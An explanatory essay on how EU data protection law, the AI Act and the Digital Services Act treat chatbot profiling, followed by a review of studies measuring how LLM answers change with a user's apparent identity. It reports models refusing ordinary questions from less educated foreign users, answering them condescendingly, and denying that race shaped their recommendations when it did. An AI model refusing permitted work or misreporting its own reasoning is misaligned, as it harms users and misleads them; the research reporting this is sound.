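In July 2026, the CJEU set a limit on when data count as health data because of what can be inferred from them. Austria's anti-doping bodies publish the names of athletes they have banned, and four athletes objected. In its *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2026) in *NADA Austria*, the Court repeated that data concern health if someone could work out a person's state of health from them by "collation or deduction". But it held that news of a ban is not, in principle, health data, and that even the name of the banned substance found in an athlete's body generally isn't either. The substance's name can become health data in combination with other information, for example if the athlete took it because of a specific medical condition without applying for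 a medical exemption.

"Mere possibility" therefore overstates the law. One could always speculate about the health of an athlete who took steroids, but the Court required information that connects the substance to the athlete's own health. A medicine usually has that connection because people buy medicines to treat illnesses, whereas an athlete may take a banned substance simply to win.

### A diet and a holiday

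Suppose a user asks an assistant for a week of low-carbohydrate dinners. Many people eat this way to lose weight or because a friend recommended it, so the request alone, like the bare name of a banned substance, doesn't show that the user has a health condition. If the user also asks how to adjust an insulin dose to each meal, a reader would conclude that the user, or someone the user cooks for, has diabetes. Under *Lindenapotheke*, the conversation is probably health data about the user even though the insulin may be for someone else.

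Even if the user asked about insulin three weeks before requesting the recipe, the two conversations together are "capable of revealing" the illness, as long as the service can retrieve the older one. The Article 29 Working Party's guidelines on profiling give a similar example, in which someone infers a person's health from food shopping records combined with data on the energy content of the food.

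Holiday requests can reveal other categories of sensitive data. A request for a fortnight in Portugal in June reveals nothing that Article 9 covers. But a man who asks for a quiet hotel for himself and his husband reveals his sexual orientation about as directly as the partner's name did in *OT*. Someone who asks for flights to Mecca for the Hajj, the annual Muslim pilgrimage, also reveals their religion.

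The assistant doesn't have to draw the conclusion itself in any of these examples. A conversation can be special category data even if the assistant only finds the flights and infers nothing about the traveller.

### Would almost every chat be sensitive?

One objection is that this test covers too much. People tell assistants about their meals, families, sleep and worries, and with enough of these details an attentive reader could infer something about almost anyone's health or beliefs. As models improve, more conversations would fall under Article 9 even if users wrote the same things. The rule on mixed data makes this worse, because one remark about a migraine could make a whole transcript sensitive. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining special category data*, describes a similar difficulty in online advertising, where companies can infer sensitive traits from ordinary technical signals. The special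 category no longer singles out the data that need special care if a request for soup recipes gets the same protection as a medical record.

A defender of the broad test can reply that a narrower one would be easy to get around, since a company could infer a user's religion from meals and travel dates instead of asking about it. The Court has reasoned similarly, holding that excluding indirect disclosures would undermine the protection. The broad test still allows such conversations if an exception applies, most obviously the user's explicit consent.

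The objection also depends on models being good at deducing such traits, and *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* gives some reason to doubt that they are. That is only partly reassuring, because recognising an illness that someone describes is much easier than guessing a demographic group.

*NADA Austria* provides a better answer, because it treats a weak connection to health as "generally insufficient" to bring data within Article 9. On that basis, most questions about recipes and beaches fall outside the article, though a substantial minority fall within it. The Court has not set a numerical threshold, and its wording leaves plenty of room for argument about a gluten-free diet.

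The mixed-data rule remains a problem for chat services even if they filter out sensitive messages as they arrive. The rule applies only if the company cannot separate the sensitive items when it collects the data, but a filter would have to scan the sensitive messages to detect them, and automated scanning is already processing.

### An activation that nobody labels or stores

Suppose a logged-in user writes to an assistant in a regional dialect. The model's activations briefly contain a pattern from which a linear probe could predict that the user left school early. Nobody runs a probe, and the software discards the activations once the reply is finished. It is unclear whether the company running the assistant has processed personal data about the user's education.

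Two official texts that seem to address this are actually about a model's weights, the numbers that training fixes and that are the same for every user. In *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), the Hamburg data protection authority (HmbBfDI) argued that the weights contain no personal data. Training breaks a name such as Mia Müller into the fragments "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller" and records how often such fragments occur together. The authority argued that these frequencies, unlike the exam answers in *Nowak* or the facts in *YS*, have no "direct, targeted association" with a person. It also doubted that attacks which extract training data from a model prove otherwise, since they take a lot of effort and may be illegal.

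The EDPB's opinion, adopted five months later, rejects this as a general rule. Regulators have to decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous, which it is only if the likelihood of obtaining personal data from it by reasonable means is insignificant. The Hamburg authority may no longer hold its original view. According to two unnamed sources cited in a submission by a University of Erlangen–Nuremberg researcher (FAU, 2025), the authority explicitly gave it up at a Cologne court hearing about Meta's AI training.

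Neither text covers activations, the numbers a model computes during a conversation. The HmbBfDI accepts that people's rights cover a chatbot's inputs and outputs, and the EDPB states that the GDPR applies to personal data collected while a model is in use. The EDPB's opinion explicitly excludes special category data and profiling. Any answer about activations therefore has to extend arguments made about other subjects.

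The case for treating activations as personal data starts with the EDPB's observation that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) shows mathematically that, in the type of network behind most chat assistants, two different prompts almost surely produce different activations. It describes the activations as "the prompt in disguise" and presents an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from them. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) tests another recovery method and recommends treating the last layer's activations as no less sensitive than the original text. Both methods need access to the inside of the model, which the company running it normally has.

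Given this result, one of the Hamburg authority's arguments about weights leads to the opposite conclusion for activations. The authority distinguished weights from encrypted text because encryption preserves all the information and a key restores it, whereas nothing restores the complete training data from the weights. Activations preserve the prompt, so by this test they are like encrypted text. The Austrian credit case also supports treating weights and activations differently. The weights resemble the general statistics in that case because they are the same for everyone, while the activations come from one user's message.

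A sceptic can accept all this and still deny that the company held data about the user's education. Recovering the prompt from the activations shows that they contain what the user wrote, not that they contain a further guess about the writer. The probe may produce that guess rather than detect one already in the activations. If everything a classifier could infer from a text were already separate personal data, a one-line email would be a record of its author's age, schooling and mood even if nobody had analysed it. As with the legal analysis in *YS*, the user also cannot check or correct the activations, which are gone by the time the reply is complete.

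The argument from *YS* is weak, because *Nowak* separates what counts as personal data from the rights that follow. The short life of the numbers cannot be decisive either. If it were, a lender could escape the law by deleting each credit score right after refusing the loan. The sceptic's point about the probe is much stronger, and it suggests treating the user's message separately from the guess about the user.

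Activations computed from an identifiable user's message are personal data, because they are that message in another form. An estimate of the user's schooling is also personal data, but only if the model forms one. A successful probe does not show that it does, though an ablation that changes the reply would be good evidence, unless it works by removing the dialect itself. The estimate would then relate to the user through its effect, which is enough under *Nowak*, even though nobody had labelled it.

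Whether the model makes a separate guess matters less for special category data, because Article 9 of the GDPR already covers data from which someone could deduce the sensitive fact. If a message about insulin doses reveals that its writer has diabetes, the activations that preserve the message reveal it too, even if the model never infers it.

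## Legal duties that follow from profiling and from automated decisions

Profiling is legal in the EU, often even without the user's consent. The GDPR imposes duties on a company that profiles its users, and stricter duties if the company lets software make important decisions about people. The AI Act and the Digital Services Act use the same definition of profiling but attach different consequences to it.

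### What ordinary profiling requires

Any use of personal data needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR. The three that suit a commercial chat service are the user's consent, the performance of a contract with the user, and the company's legitimate interests, if the user's interests do not outweigh them. The legal basis determines how a user can stop the profiling. Users can withdraw consent at any time, and they can object to processing based on legitimate interests. If the company needs the data for a contract, neither right applies, and users can stop the profiling only by ending the contract.

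A company might therefore prefer to rely on the contract, but the Court of Justice made that difficult in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*. It held that processing is necessary for a contract only if it is objectively indispensable to the contract's purpose. The Court doubted that a social network has to personalize its content, since the network could offer an equivalent service without personalization. The nurse who states her job and asks for clinical detail is an easy case, because the assistant has to use that information to give her the answer she wants. A background process that compiles memories is harder to defend as indispensable, because ChatGPT also works without memory.

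Article 21 gives users the right to object to profiling based on legitimate interests, but they have to give reasons relating to their own situation. For example, a dyslexic engineer who keeps getting simplified explanations might have to say why they are a problem. The company must then stop the profiling unless it shows compelling grounds that override the user's. If the profiling is for direct marketing, users don't need to give a reason and the company must always stop.

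If a user objects to a saved note, the company can easily comply by deleting the note. An objection is harder to honour when the model internally infers something about the user from the spelling in a message, because the model still has to read the message to answer it. The company would have to stop the model from reacting to the spelling, and may not know how.

The company also has to inform its users, which under Recital 60 of the GDPR includes telling them that they are being profiled and what the consequences are. Articles 13 and 15 require "meaningful information about the logic involved" for the automated decisions covered by Article 22. This applies "at least in those cases", so a company may sometimes owe such an explanation for other profiling, but the text does not specify when.

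Finally, Article 35 requires a company to write an analysis of the risks, called an impact assessment, before it starts processing that is likely to put people at high risk. One of its examples is the systematic and extensive evaluation of people, including by profiling, as a basis for decisions with serious effects. This example is not limited to solely automated decisions, so a bank needs the assessment even if its staff make the final decision on each loan. Another example is the use of special category data on a large scale. A popular chat service probably needs an assessment for that reason alone, because so many people tell it about their illnesses.

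### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on them if these rest "solely" on automated processing, which can include profiling. It allows such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. A decision based on special category data also requires explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest.

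The law firm Covington (2025) explains that "solely" means nobody is meaningfully involved in the decision. The Article 29 Working Party's examples of decisions with serious effects include those that affect someone's access to credit, health services, employment or education.

Routine approval by staff is not enough to take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. According to Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary, the test is whether a human "actually intervenes with genuine decision-making authority". *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an 825 million euro fine on Uber to automated decisions under Article 22.

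The leading case on what counts as a decision is *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), a 2023 judgment about the German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weight of each factor secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

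The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan almost every time. The Court of Justice wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If the refusal alone counted as a decision, the applicant could demand an explanation only from the lender, which does not know how the agency calculates its scores.

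The Court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which binds companies whether or not anyone complains.

The reasoning extends to a company that sells rankings of job candidates to employers who nearly always follow them. It also covers written output, since a two-sentence summary that calls a candidate unsuitable can settle the outcome as firmly as a score. A recruiter who reads the summary next to the CV is more likely to notice a mistake, but that only helps if the recruiter has the time and authority to act on it.

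The judgment does not specify how strongly a lender has to draw on a score. A lender that almost always follows the score clearly meets the test, unlike one that treats it as a minor factor among many. For cases in between, a regulator could count how often staff depart from the score's recommendation. Few departures would be suspicious, although they might also mean that the recommendations are good.

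### Explaining the procedure actually applied

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated credit check rated the customer's creditworthiness as too low. The customer wanted to know how the check reached that result.

The Court of Justice held that people in this position are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not satisfy this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. It might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. If the company wants to protect trade secrets, it has to disclose the disputed information to a court or regulator, which weighs both sides' interests.

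This duty is hard to meet with a language model. A traditional credit formula has a fixed list of inputs, and its owner knows how much each one counts. A model that reads a loan file has billions of weights, and listing them would not help the applicant understand the decision. The bank could ask the model for its reasons, but the generated answer might not match the process that produced the recommendation. A plausible answer is not enough, because the Court requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied".

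The Court's suggestion about different data is more promising. The bank could change one detail in the file, such as the postcode, and run the model again, much as Tonneau and colleagues varied the cues in their health questions. It would have to repeat this many times, because the same file can produce different answers by chance. Changing one detail at a time would also miss effects that appear only when several details change together. Still, it would be useful for an applicant to learn that a different postcode would usually have led to a loan.

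A user who only gets a simplified explanation of compound interest probably cannot demand any of this, at least if other courts follow Austria's and apply the right only to decisions covered by Article 22.

### Advice that the user is free to ignore

People ask chatbots what salary to request, whether to see a doctor about a pain and whether to appeal against an eviction. A wrong answer can lose them a lot of money or harm their health, but they decide for themselves whether to follow it.

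Suppose a woman asks what salary to request for a new job, and the model suggests a lower figure because it has inferred that she is a woman. She requests that amount, gets it, and earns less for years. This significantly affects her finances, and no human at the company running the model took part in the answer. Her own choice does not obviously count as human involvement, because Article 22 guarantees intervention "on the part of the controller". The main uncertainty is whether the suggestion is a decision.

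A chatbot's answer is arguably a decision when the user relies on it. In *SCHUFA*, the Court treated an output as a decision because somebody else relied on it, and some users rely on a chatbot as heavily as lenders rely on a credit score. The Working Party also accepts that an automated system can harm someone partly through that person's own choices. It says targeted advertising can have a significant effect, and gives the example of a person in financial difficulty who regularly sees advertisements for high-interest loans, signs up for one and falls further into debt.

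In *SCHUFA*, however, the lender used the score against the applicant, who could do nothing about it. The woman can request more than the model suggests, look up what others earn or ask the model again. A right not to be "subject to" a decision fits best when somebody else imposes the decision. If advice counted as a decision, a route planner would also be making a decision about a driver whenever it suggested a road that turned out to be dangerous.

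The loan advertisements illustrate a significant effect rather than a decision, so they do not remove this difficulty. The decision there is presumably the advertiser's choice to target this person. A chatbot would come closer to this example if the company had set it up to steer users who seem short of money towards a partner's loans. Without a setup like that, advice probably falls outside Article 22, even when it is bad and tailored to a trait. The company still has to meet the GDPR's general duties, including fairness and accuracy, and discrimination law may also apply.

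A chatbot makes an automated decision when it controls access to something the user needs. For example, a hospital's chatbot decides on a patient's access to health care if it assesses their symptoms and alone determines whether they get an appointment. A housing office's chatbot gives advice if it wrongly tells a tenant that an appeal is pointless, but it makes a decision if it closes the tenant's file. An employer that has a model propose every pay rise and always approves the figures has also made automated decisions about its employees, although an employee who asks the same model what rise to request receives only advice.

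California's rules on automated decision technology also focus on decisions. The state's consumer privacy law defines profiling in nearly the same words as the GDPR, but the rules its privacy agency finalised in September 2025 apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. From 1 January 2027, a business that uses such technology for a "significant decision" must give notice beforehand, explain the logic on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. A significant decision is one that provides or denies financial services, housing, education, work or health care, and advertising does not count. For a decision to have human involvement, someone must be able to interpret the output, consider it along with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision, which is more specific than anything in Article 22. The main difference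 is that Europe prohibits these decisions unless an exception applies, while California generally allows them until the person opts out. A chatbot's suggestion about salary would probably fall outside the Californian rules too, because the chatbot's operator does not provide or deny the job.

### How the AI Act uses the definition

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses the definition of profiling in Article 4(4) of the GDPR, so the dispute about what "evaluate" means also affects the Act.

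The EU AI Act imposes its heaviest duties, such as risk management, technical documentation and human oversight, on high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including education, employment, and essential services such as credit. Under Article 6(3), a system with one of these uses is not considered high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares an assessment that a human will make. This exemption does not apply to a system that profiles people, which is always high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III.

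An employer that uses a model only to convert CVs into a common format is using it for a narrow procedural task, and the model doesn't evaluate anyone. If the employer also has the model mark which candidates seem reliable, it profiles them, and the exemption in Article 6(3) of the AI Act no longer applies, even if a recruiter reads every CV and makes every decision. Article 6(3) is stricter here than Article 22 of the GDPR, under which the recruiter's involvement would matter a great deal.

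Profiling does not by itself make a system high-risk. A general chatbot that remembers its users' favourite bands may well profile them, but Annex III does not list music recommendations. The same chatbot can become high-risk if someone uses it for a purpose that Annex III does list. Under Article 25, a company that repurposes a general system in this way, such as a bank that bought an ordinary chatbot, takes on the duties of its provider. The homework assistant described earlier could also be high-risk if a school uses it to estimate pupils' ability, because Annex III covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes in schools, including to steer how pupils learn. It might not be high-risk if pupils use it privately at home.

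These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but on 7 May 2026 the EU institutions provisionally agreed to amend the AI Act, as Noerr's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* gives the new date for the areas in Annex III as 2 December 2027. High-risk systems in regulated products follow on 2 August 2028.

The bans in Article 5 of the EU AI Act have applied since 2 February 2025. The only one that mentions profiling forbids using AI to predict, based solely on profiling or on an assessment of personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. Using a model to estimate from someone's chat history alone whether they are likely to commit fraud would break this rule. The police can still use software to support a human assessment based on objective facts linked to a crime.

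Other bans concern uses for which profiling can supply the information:

- Social scoring, which means rating people over time by their behaviour or by known, inferred or predicted characteristics, if the rating leads to unjustified treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated context.
- Exploiting vulnerabilities that result from age, disability or a difficult social or economic situation, in a way that distorts people's behaviour and causes or is likely to cause significant harm.
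- Using biometric data, such as a face or voice, to deduce someone's race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation.
- Inferring emotions from biometric data at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.

The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities is the most relevant to chatbots. An assistant that identifies lonely or indebted users and presses them to spend money could break it even if the company didn't intend to exploit them, because the ban covers a system's effect as well as its objective. Adapting to a vulnerability does not by itself break the ban. For example, an assistant that infers a user is struggling with debt and suggests free advice doesn't harm them.

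The two biometric bans are narrower. An assistant that infers a user's ethnic origin from written dialect does not use biometric data in the ordinary sense, but one that infers it from the sound of their voice might. Inferring ethnic origin from text therefore falls mainly under the GDPR. The recent amendments do not change this. According to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, they extend the Act's restrictions to harmful uses such as non-consensual intimate deepfakes and AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

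### Advertising and recommendations under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act also uses the GDPR's definition of profiling. Article 26 forbids online platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling that uses special category data, even with explicit consent. Under Article 28, they may not show profiling-based advertisements to users whom they know with reasonable certainty to be minors. Article 38 requires very large platforms and search engines to offer a recommender option that is not based on profiling. The first very large services had to comply from August 2023, and the Act has applied in full since 17 February 2024.

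It is unclear how much of this applies to a chatbot. Articles 26 and 28 bind online platforms, which store information for their users and spread it to the public. A private conversation does not reach the public, so an advertisement next to a chatbot's answer may fall outside both articles. The GDPR would still restrict the use of sensitive data to select the advertisement.

Article 38 applies only to services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. The duties begin four months after the Commission notifies a service of its designation. The Commission's first list, from April 2023, included Google Search and Bing but no stand-alone chatbot. OpenAI later reported that ChatGPT's search function averaged about 120 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to September 2025. The Commission then started assessing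 whether to designate it.

Even for a designated chatbot, someone would have to work out what counts as an answer without profiling. A search engine can rank links without using the user's history, but a chatbot with its memory switched off still reads the user's message and may adapt to the dialect in it. Switching off the memory would probably be enough on the narrow reading of "evaluate", but it might not be on the broad reading, because adapting to dialect could then be profiling.

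### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments mentioned earlier. The amendments to the AI Act were a separate part and moved faster. The part that amends the GDPR, including Article 22, is still under negotiation.

The Commission proposed replacing the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement that a decision "may be based solely on automated processing" in the same three situations as before. It also proposed changing when a decision counts as necessary for a contract. Under the Working Party's narrow reading of the current rule, a fully automated decision is not necessary if the company could reach the same goal by effective and less intrusive means. Under the proposal, a fully automated decision could count as necessary even if a human could make it instead. A company with several equally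 effective automated methods would only have to choose the least intrusive one.

EDRi (2026) objects that this turns a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. The new opening allows automated decisions in the same three situations, so on its own it might change little. But courts tend to interpret exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, and they might interpret the conditions of a permission more broadly. EDRi also objects that the contract test gives companies much more discretion. For example, a bank that currently has to show why its staff could not assess small loans would no longer need to do so, though applicants could still ask for human intervention after a refusal.

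The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, moved away from the Commission's version. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the Council's draft of February 2026 removed the change to the structure of Article 22. The June draft, in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), still replaces the article, but the new text begins by restoring the right not to be subject to an automated decision. It also keeps the safeguards of human intervention and contestation. However, one of the draft's recitals lets a company automate a decision that a human could also make, which appears to retain the Commission's looser contract test and so would widen that exception to the right.

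White does not mention Article 22 in a news summary of the governments' final position of 21 October 2026 (ST 14756/26). This may mean that the governments did not return to the Commission's more controversial wording, but the omission is weak evidence, especially about the contract test.

The Commission's proposed Article 88c, another part of the package, may matter more for ordinary personalization. It would let a company rely on legitimate interests to process personal data for developing and operating AI systems, unless the person's interests outweigh the company's or another law requires consent. Because it covers operation, a chat service could try to rely on it to adapt its answers. The Commission's text gave people an unconditional right to object. The campaign group noyb reports in *AI* (2026) that the October version, now numbered Article 88bis, refers instead to the existing right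 in Article 21, which would apply anyway. If noyb is right, users who object to this processing would generally have to give reasons, as they do now.

noyb also claims that the new article would let companies do almost anything with personal data in the context of AI. That is a campaigner's reading, and Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, describes the change more cautiously. Rudl writes that Article 6 of the GDPR would remain the legal basis for AI training, including a right to object, but calls that basis shaky.

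The European Parliament still has to settle its position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. A joint draft report by two of its committees largely keeps the GDPR safeguards on automated decision-making proposed in an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The Parliament and the Council then have to agree on a common text. Until that text takes effect, the current Article 22 and the judgments on it still apply.

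## How far answers change with who the user seems to be

An assistant's answers can involve profiling only if something about the user affects them. Researchers have mostly tested this by changing the information a model gets about the user and comparing its answers. The effects range from almost nothing to a drop of about 26 percentage points in accuracy, and they depend heavily on how the model gets that information.

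### The paired design

In a paired design, researchers ask a model the same question twice and change only the user's apparent identity. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) cites a similar experiment from 2004, in which researchers sent employers thousands of fictitious job applications. Applications with white-sounding names such as Emily or Greg received 50 percent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names such as Lakisha or Jamal.

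A chatbot's answers to two users can also differ by chance. Suppose a user asks for project ideas for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering, and the model picks each meaning half the time regardless of who asks. If researchers pair each answer to a woman with an answer to a man, a quarter of the pairs will look stereotyped, with education for the woman and engineering for the man, and another quarter will show the reverse. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtract the rate of reversed pairs from the rate of stereotyped ones. The result is zero in this example, and it rises above zero only if the user's name shifts the odds.

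Researchers also have to decide which differences are bad. Most choose questions whose right answer does not depend on the user's trait, so that any consistent difference is a fault. They often allow only "yes", "no" or a number, which makes the answers easy to compare but rules out many changes that a user might welcome, such as a simpler explanation. The studies therefore provide little direct evidence about cases where a user misspells words and gets a simplified account of compound interest.

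### Dialect, biographies and names in 2024

Three studies from 2024 shaped later research. They signalled the user's traits to the model in different ways and reached very different conclusions about how much those traits change its answers.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, used an existing collection of 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a translation into standard American English. One of the original tweets begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". They gave one version or the other to 12 models, the newest of which was GPT-4, and asked what the writer was like. They got similar results with unmatched tweets in the two dialects. The prompts never mentioned race, so it was implied only by the dialect.

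The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials with a tweet as the only evidence, they convicted these speakers 68.7 percent of the time, compared with 62.1 percent for speakers of standard English. When told that the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7 percent of African American English speakers and 22.8 percent of standard English speakers. Neither other dialects, such as Appalachian English, nor text with random errors produced the same pattern, so a general bias against non-standard writing cannot explain it.

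The models in the study were judging a third person, like an applicant whose file a bank gives to a model, so the study doesn't show how a chatbot treats its own users. Later studies put the dialect into the user's own question and found smaller and less consistent effects. Tonneau and colleagues asked models health, salary and legal questions, each in two dialect versions. For the model that reacted most to dialect, average outcomes differed by at most 8 percent between the versions, and African American English led to better outcomes on some tasks and worse on others.

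The second study, *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024), examined the quality of answers. The researchers placed a short biography of the user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions, 1,000 on school science and 817 on common misconceptions. The biographies stated the user's education, command of English and country of origin, and some also implied these traits through style. In one, Alexei writes in broken English that he comes from a small Russian village and likes fishing.

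The clearest result comes from biographies that differed only in education, with the same hobbies and very similar language. Claude 3 Opus answered 95.6 percent of the science questions correctly without a biography, 94.8 percent for a highly educated Iranian, and only 69.3 percent for a less educated Iranian. The gap between education levels was much smaller for Americans, at 94.1 and 91.7 percent. GPT-4 showed no significant differences in this test.

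The results for the third model, Llama 3 8B, show why it is important to compare biographies with each other as well as with no biography. Its score on the science questions fell from 88.7 percent without a biography to between 66 and 77 percent with each of the four biographies, and it did almost as badly for the highly educated American as for the less educated Iranian. Including any biography seems to have lowered the score, whatever level of education it described. On the questions about misconceptions, Llama 3 did better with most of these biographies than without one.

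Claude also refused to answer 10.9 percent of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6 percent when there was no biography. For example, it declined to tell a less educated Russian which type of bomb releases most of its energy as heat, but answered "nuclear" when it knew nothing about the user. When the researchers read the refusals, they found condescending or mocking language in about 44 percent of Claude's responses to less educated users and in less than 1 percent of those to highly educated users. Some replies imitated the user's broken English.

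Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their generated biographies may be caricatures, which could exaggerate the effect, and that people seldom introduce themselves this way. The finding also depends on how the user reveals the trait. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) tested two newer open models and found that users who said they were Black got more refusals, while users who wrote in African American English or Singapore English got almost none.

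OpenAI's study, by Eloundou and colleagues, is the only one of the three based on what people actually ask a chatbot. It drew on 1.1 million first messages from ChatGPT subscribers, most of them from late 2023. The researchers had six OpenAI models answer such messages with different first names on file for the user, which implied a gender or race without stating it. Another language model then compared the answers for quality and for harmful stereotypes, such as advising Mary to become a nurse and John a doctor.

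The study found no significant difference in response quality between genders or races. Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1 percent of response pairs. The rate was higher for open-ended tasks and exceeded 2 percent for story writing with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, though the other models stayed below 1 percent on every task. These rates count only harmful differences. Some other differences might be welcome, since a user who asks for a story may like a main character of their own gender.

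OpenAI was assessing its own products using data that outsiders cannot check. Human raters largely agreed with the grading model about gender stereotypes but less so about race, so the figures on race are less reliable. Still, later research by others also found that names matter little. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, a name in the system's instructions led to significant differences between groups in only one of 24 comparisons.

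The results from Hofmann and OpenAI seem to conflict on whether training can remove such effects. In its final stages of training, a chat model learns to give answers that people prefer. Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI found that this reduced bias linked to names by a factor of three to twelve. Before this training, GPT-4o mini told a user named Melissa that "44:4" was a ratio of adults to infants and one named Anthony that it had to do with chromosomes. Afterwards it told both that 44 divided by 4 is 11. But when Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, they found that training on human preferences made the models' open statements about African Americans much more favourable without significantly changing their associations with the dialect. Both results can be right, since developers know to look for differences between names, while their training data may contain few examples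 that teach a model to treat dialects equally.

### Recommendations that follow race

A changed recommendation is harder to classify than a wrong answer, because some users want their background taken into account. In *Stereotype or Personalization?* (2024), Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues sent seven chatbots about 120,000 artificial requests to recommend American universities, or neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. Some requests stated the user's race, for example "keep in mind, I am Black". Others only implied it, through dialect or by mentioning something associated with a group, such as volunteering for an organisation that mainly serves Black communities. The rest gave no indication of race.

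The researchers used official statistics to find what share of people in each recommended place belonged to the user's racial group, and averaged these shares. When users stated their race, the recommendations shifted strongly towards places with a higher share of people of that race, except for white users, whose recommendations barely changed. Activities and organisations associated with a race had a smaller but consistent effect. Dialect alone had a minimal effect that was only occasionally significant.

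White users' results probably changed little because the default answers already suited them. When nothing in the request indicated race, the chatbots recommended places with demographics similar to those of the places they recommended to white users. Similarly, in Yan and colleagues' study, cues associated with Black users changed film recommendations in all five models tested, while cues associated with white users changed them in none. A chatbot that ignored race would therefore not serve everyone equally well. A Black student who wants to attend a historically Black university would have to say so, while a white student could get suitable suggestions without mentioning race.

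A student who writes "keep in mind, I am Black" is asking the chatbot to consider this, and may be glad to see historically Black universities on the list. But someone who mentions volunteering has only described a hobby and may not be Black, so giving them the same list could be stereotyping. Even a student who states their race may be poorly served, because the suggestions were much less varied than the real options. The neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B suggested to Black users were home to only 7.8 percent of the three cities' Black residents.

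Kantharuban and colleagues then asked each chatbot whether the user's race had influenced its recommendations. The answer was usually yes when the user had stated a race other than white, but it was yes at most 7.7 percent of the time when the user had only implied one.

The denials were often misleading. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended neighbourhoods to Black users and denied that race had played a part, the average share of Black residents was 17.1 percent, compared with 12.5 percent when the request gave no hint of race. When it said that race had mattered, the share was 36.5 percent. So the chatbot tended to acknowledge large effects and deny small ones. The denials may be honest mistakes, because the model produces the second answer by reading the conversation, which doesn't record how it arrived at the first. Even so, users cannot rely on an assistant to tell them whether it has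 tailored its advice.

A user's political views can have a similar effect. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) tested ChatGPT with conversations that implied a user's political leaning, then asked eight questions on other topics. The answers followed the implied leaning. Some users might enjoy this, but those who want to know what the evidence shows about climate policy would be worse off.

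### Real conversations before the question

Artificial cues may be stronger or cruder than those in an ordinary chat, so Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, used 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots. The conversations came from a dataset that records each person's age, gender, ethnicity and other characteristics. They added the same new question to the end of each conversation and had two open models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, answer it. The questions covered five areas, with roughly 100 to 130 in each: salaries, medical symptoms, legal rights, government benefits and politically charged facts. Most people had only implied their traits, though some may have stated them.

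In some areas, the models changed their answers to more than half of the questions depending on whether the earlier conversation came from a Black or a white person, or from a woman or a man. That share includes every question with a statistically significant difference, however small. The researchers also selected the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, and small influences can change those answers most easily.

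The differences in recommended salary were small. The largest average gap was just over 400 dollars a year, or 0.4 percent of a 100,000-dollar salary. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* repeated the test in 2026 with newer open models, found gaps of at most 571 dollars between groups, and attributed more of the variation to the topic of the earlier conversation.

The differences did not consistently favour one group. Both models recommended lower salaries to non-white people, but Llama 3 recommended higher salaries to women than to men. Both were less likely to tell women that they qualified for government benefits, even though the rules did not depend on gender. Older people were less likely than younger people with the same symptoms to be told they should see a doctor. On politically charged factual questions, women and Hispanic users were more likely to get the answer American liberals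 tend to give, while Black and older users were more likely to get the conservative one.

A doctor had checked that the right medical answer did not depend on who was asking, and the benefits questions contained all the relevant facts. These changes are therefore faults, though Kearney and colleagues measured only whether the answers were consistent, not which group got the correct ones. An older person told not to see a doctor is worse off if they needed one, but not if they only had a harmless headache.

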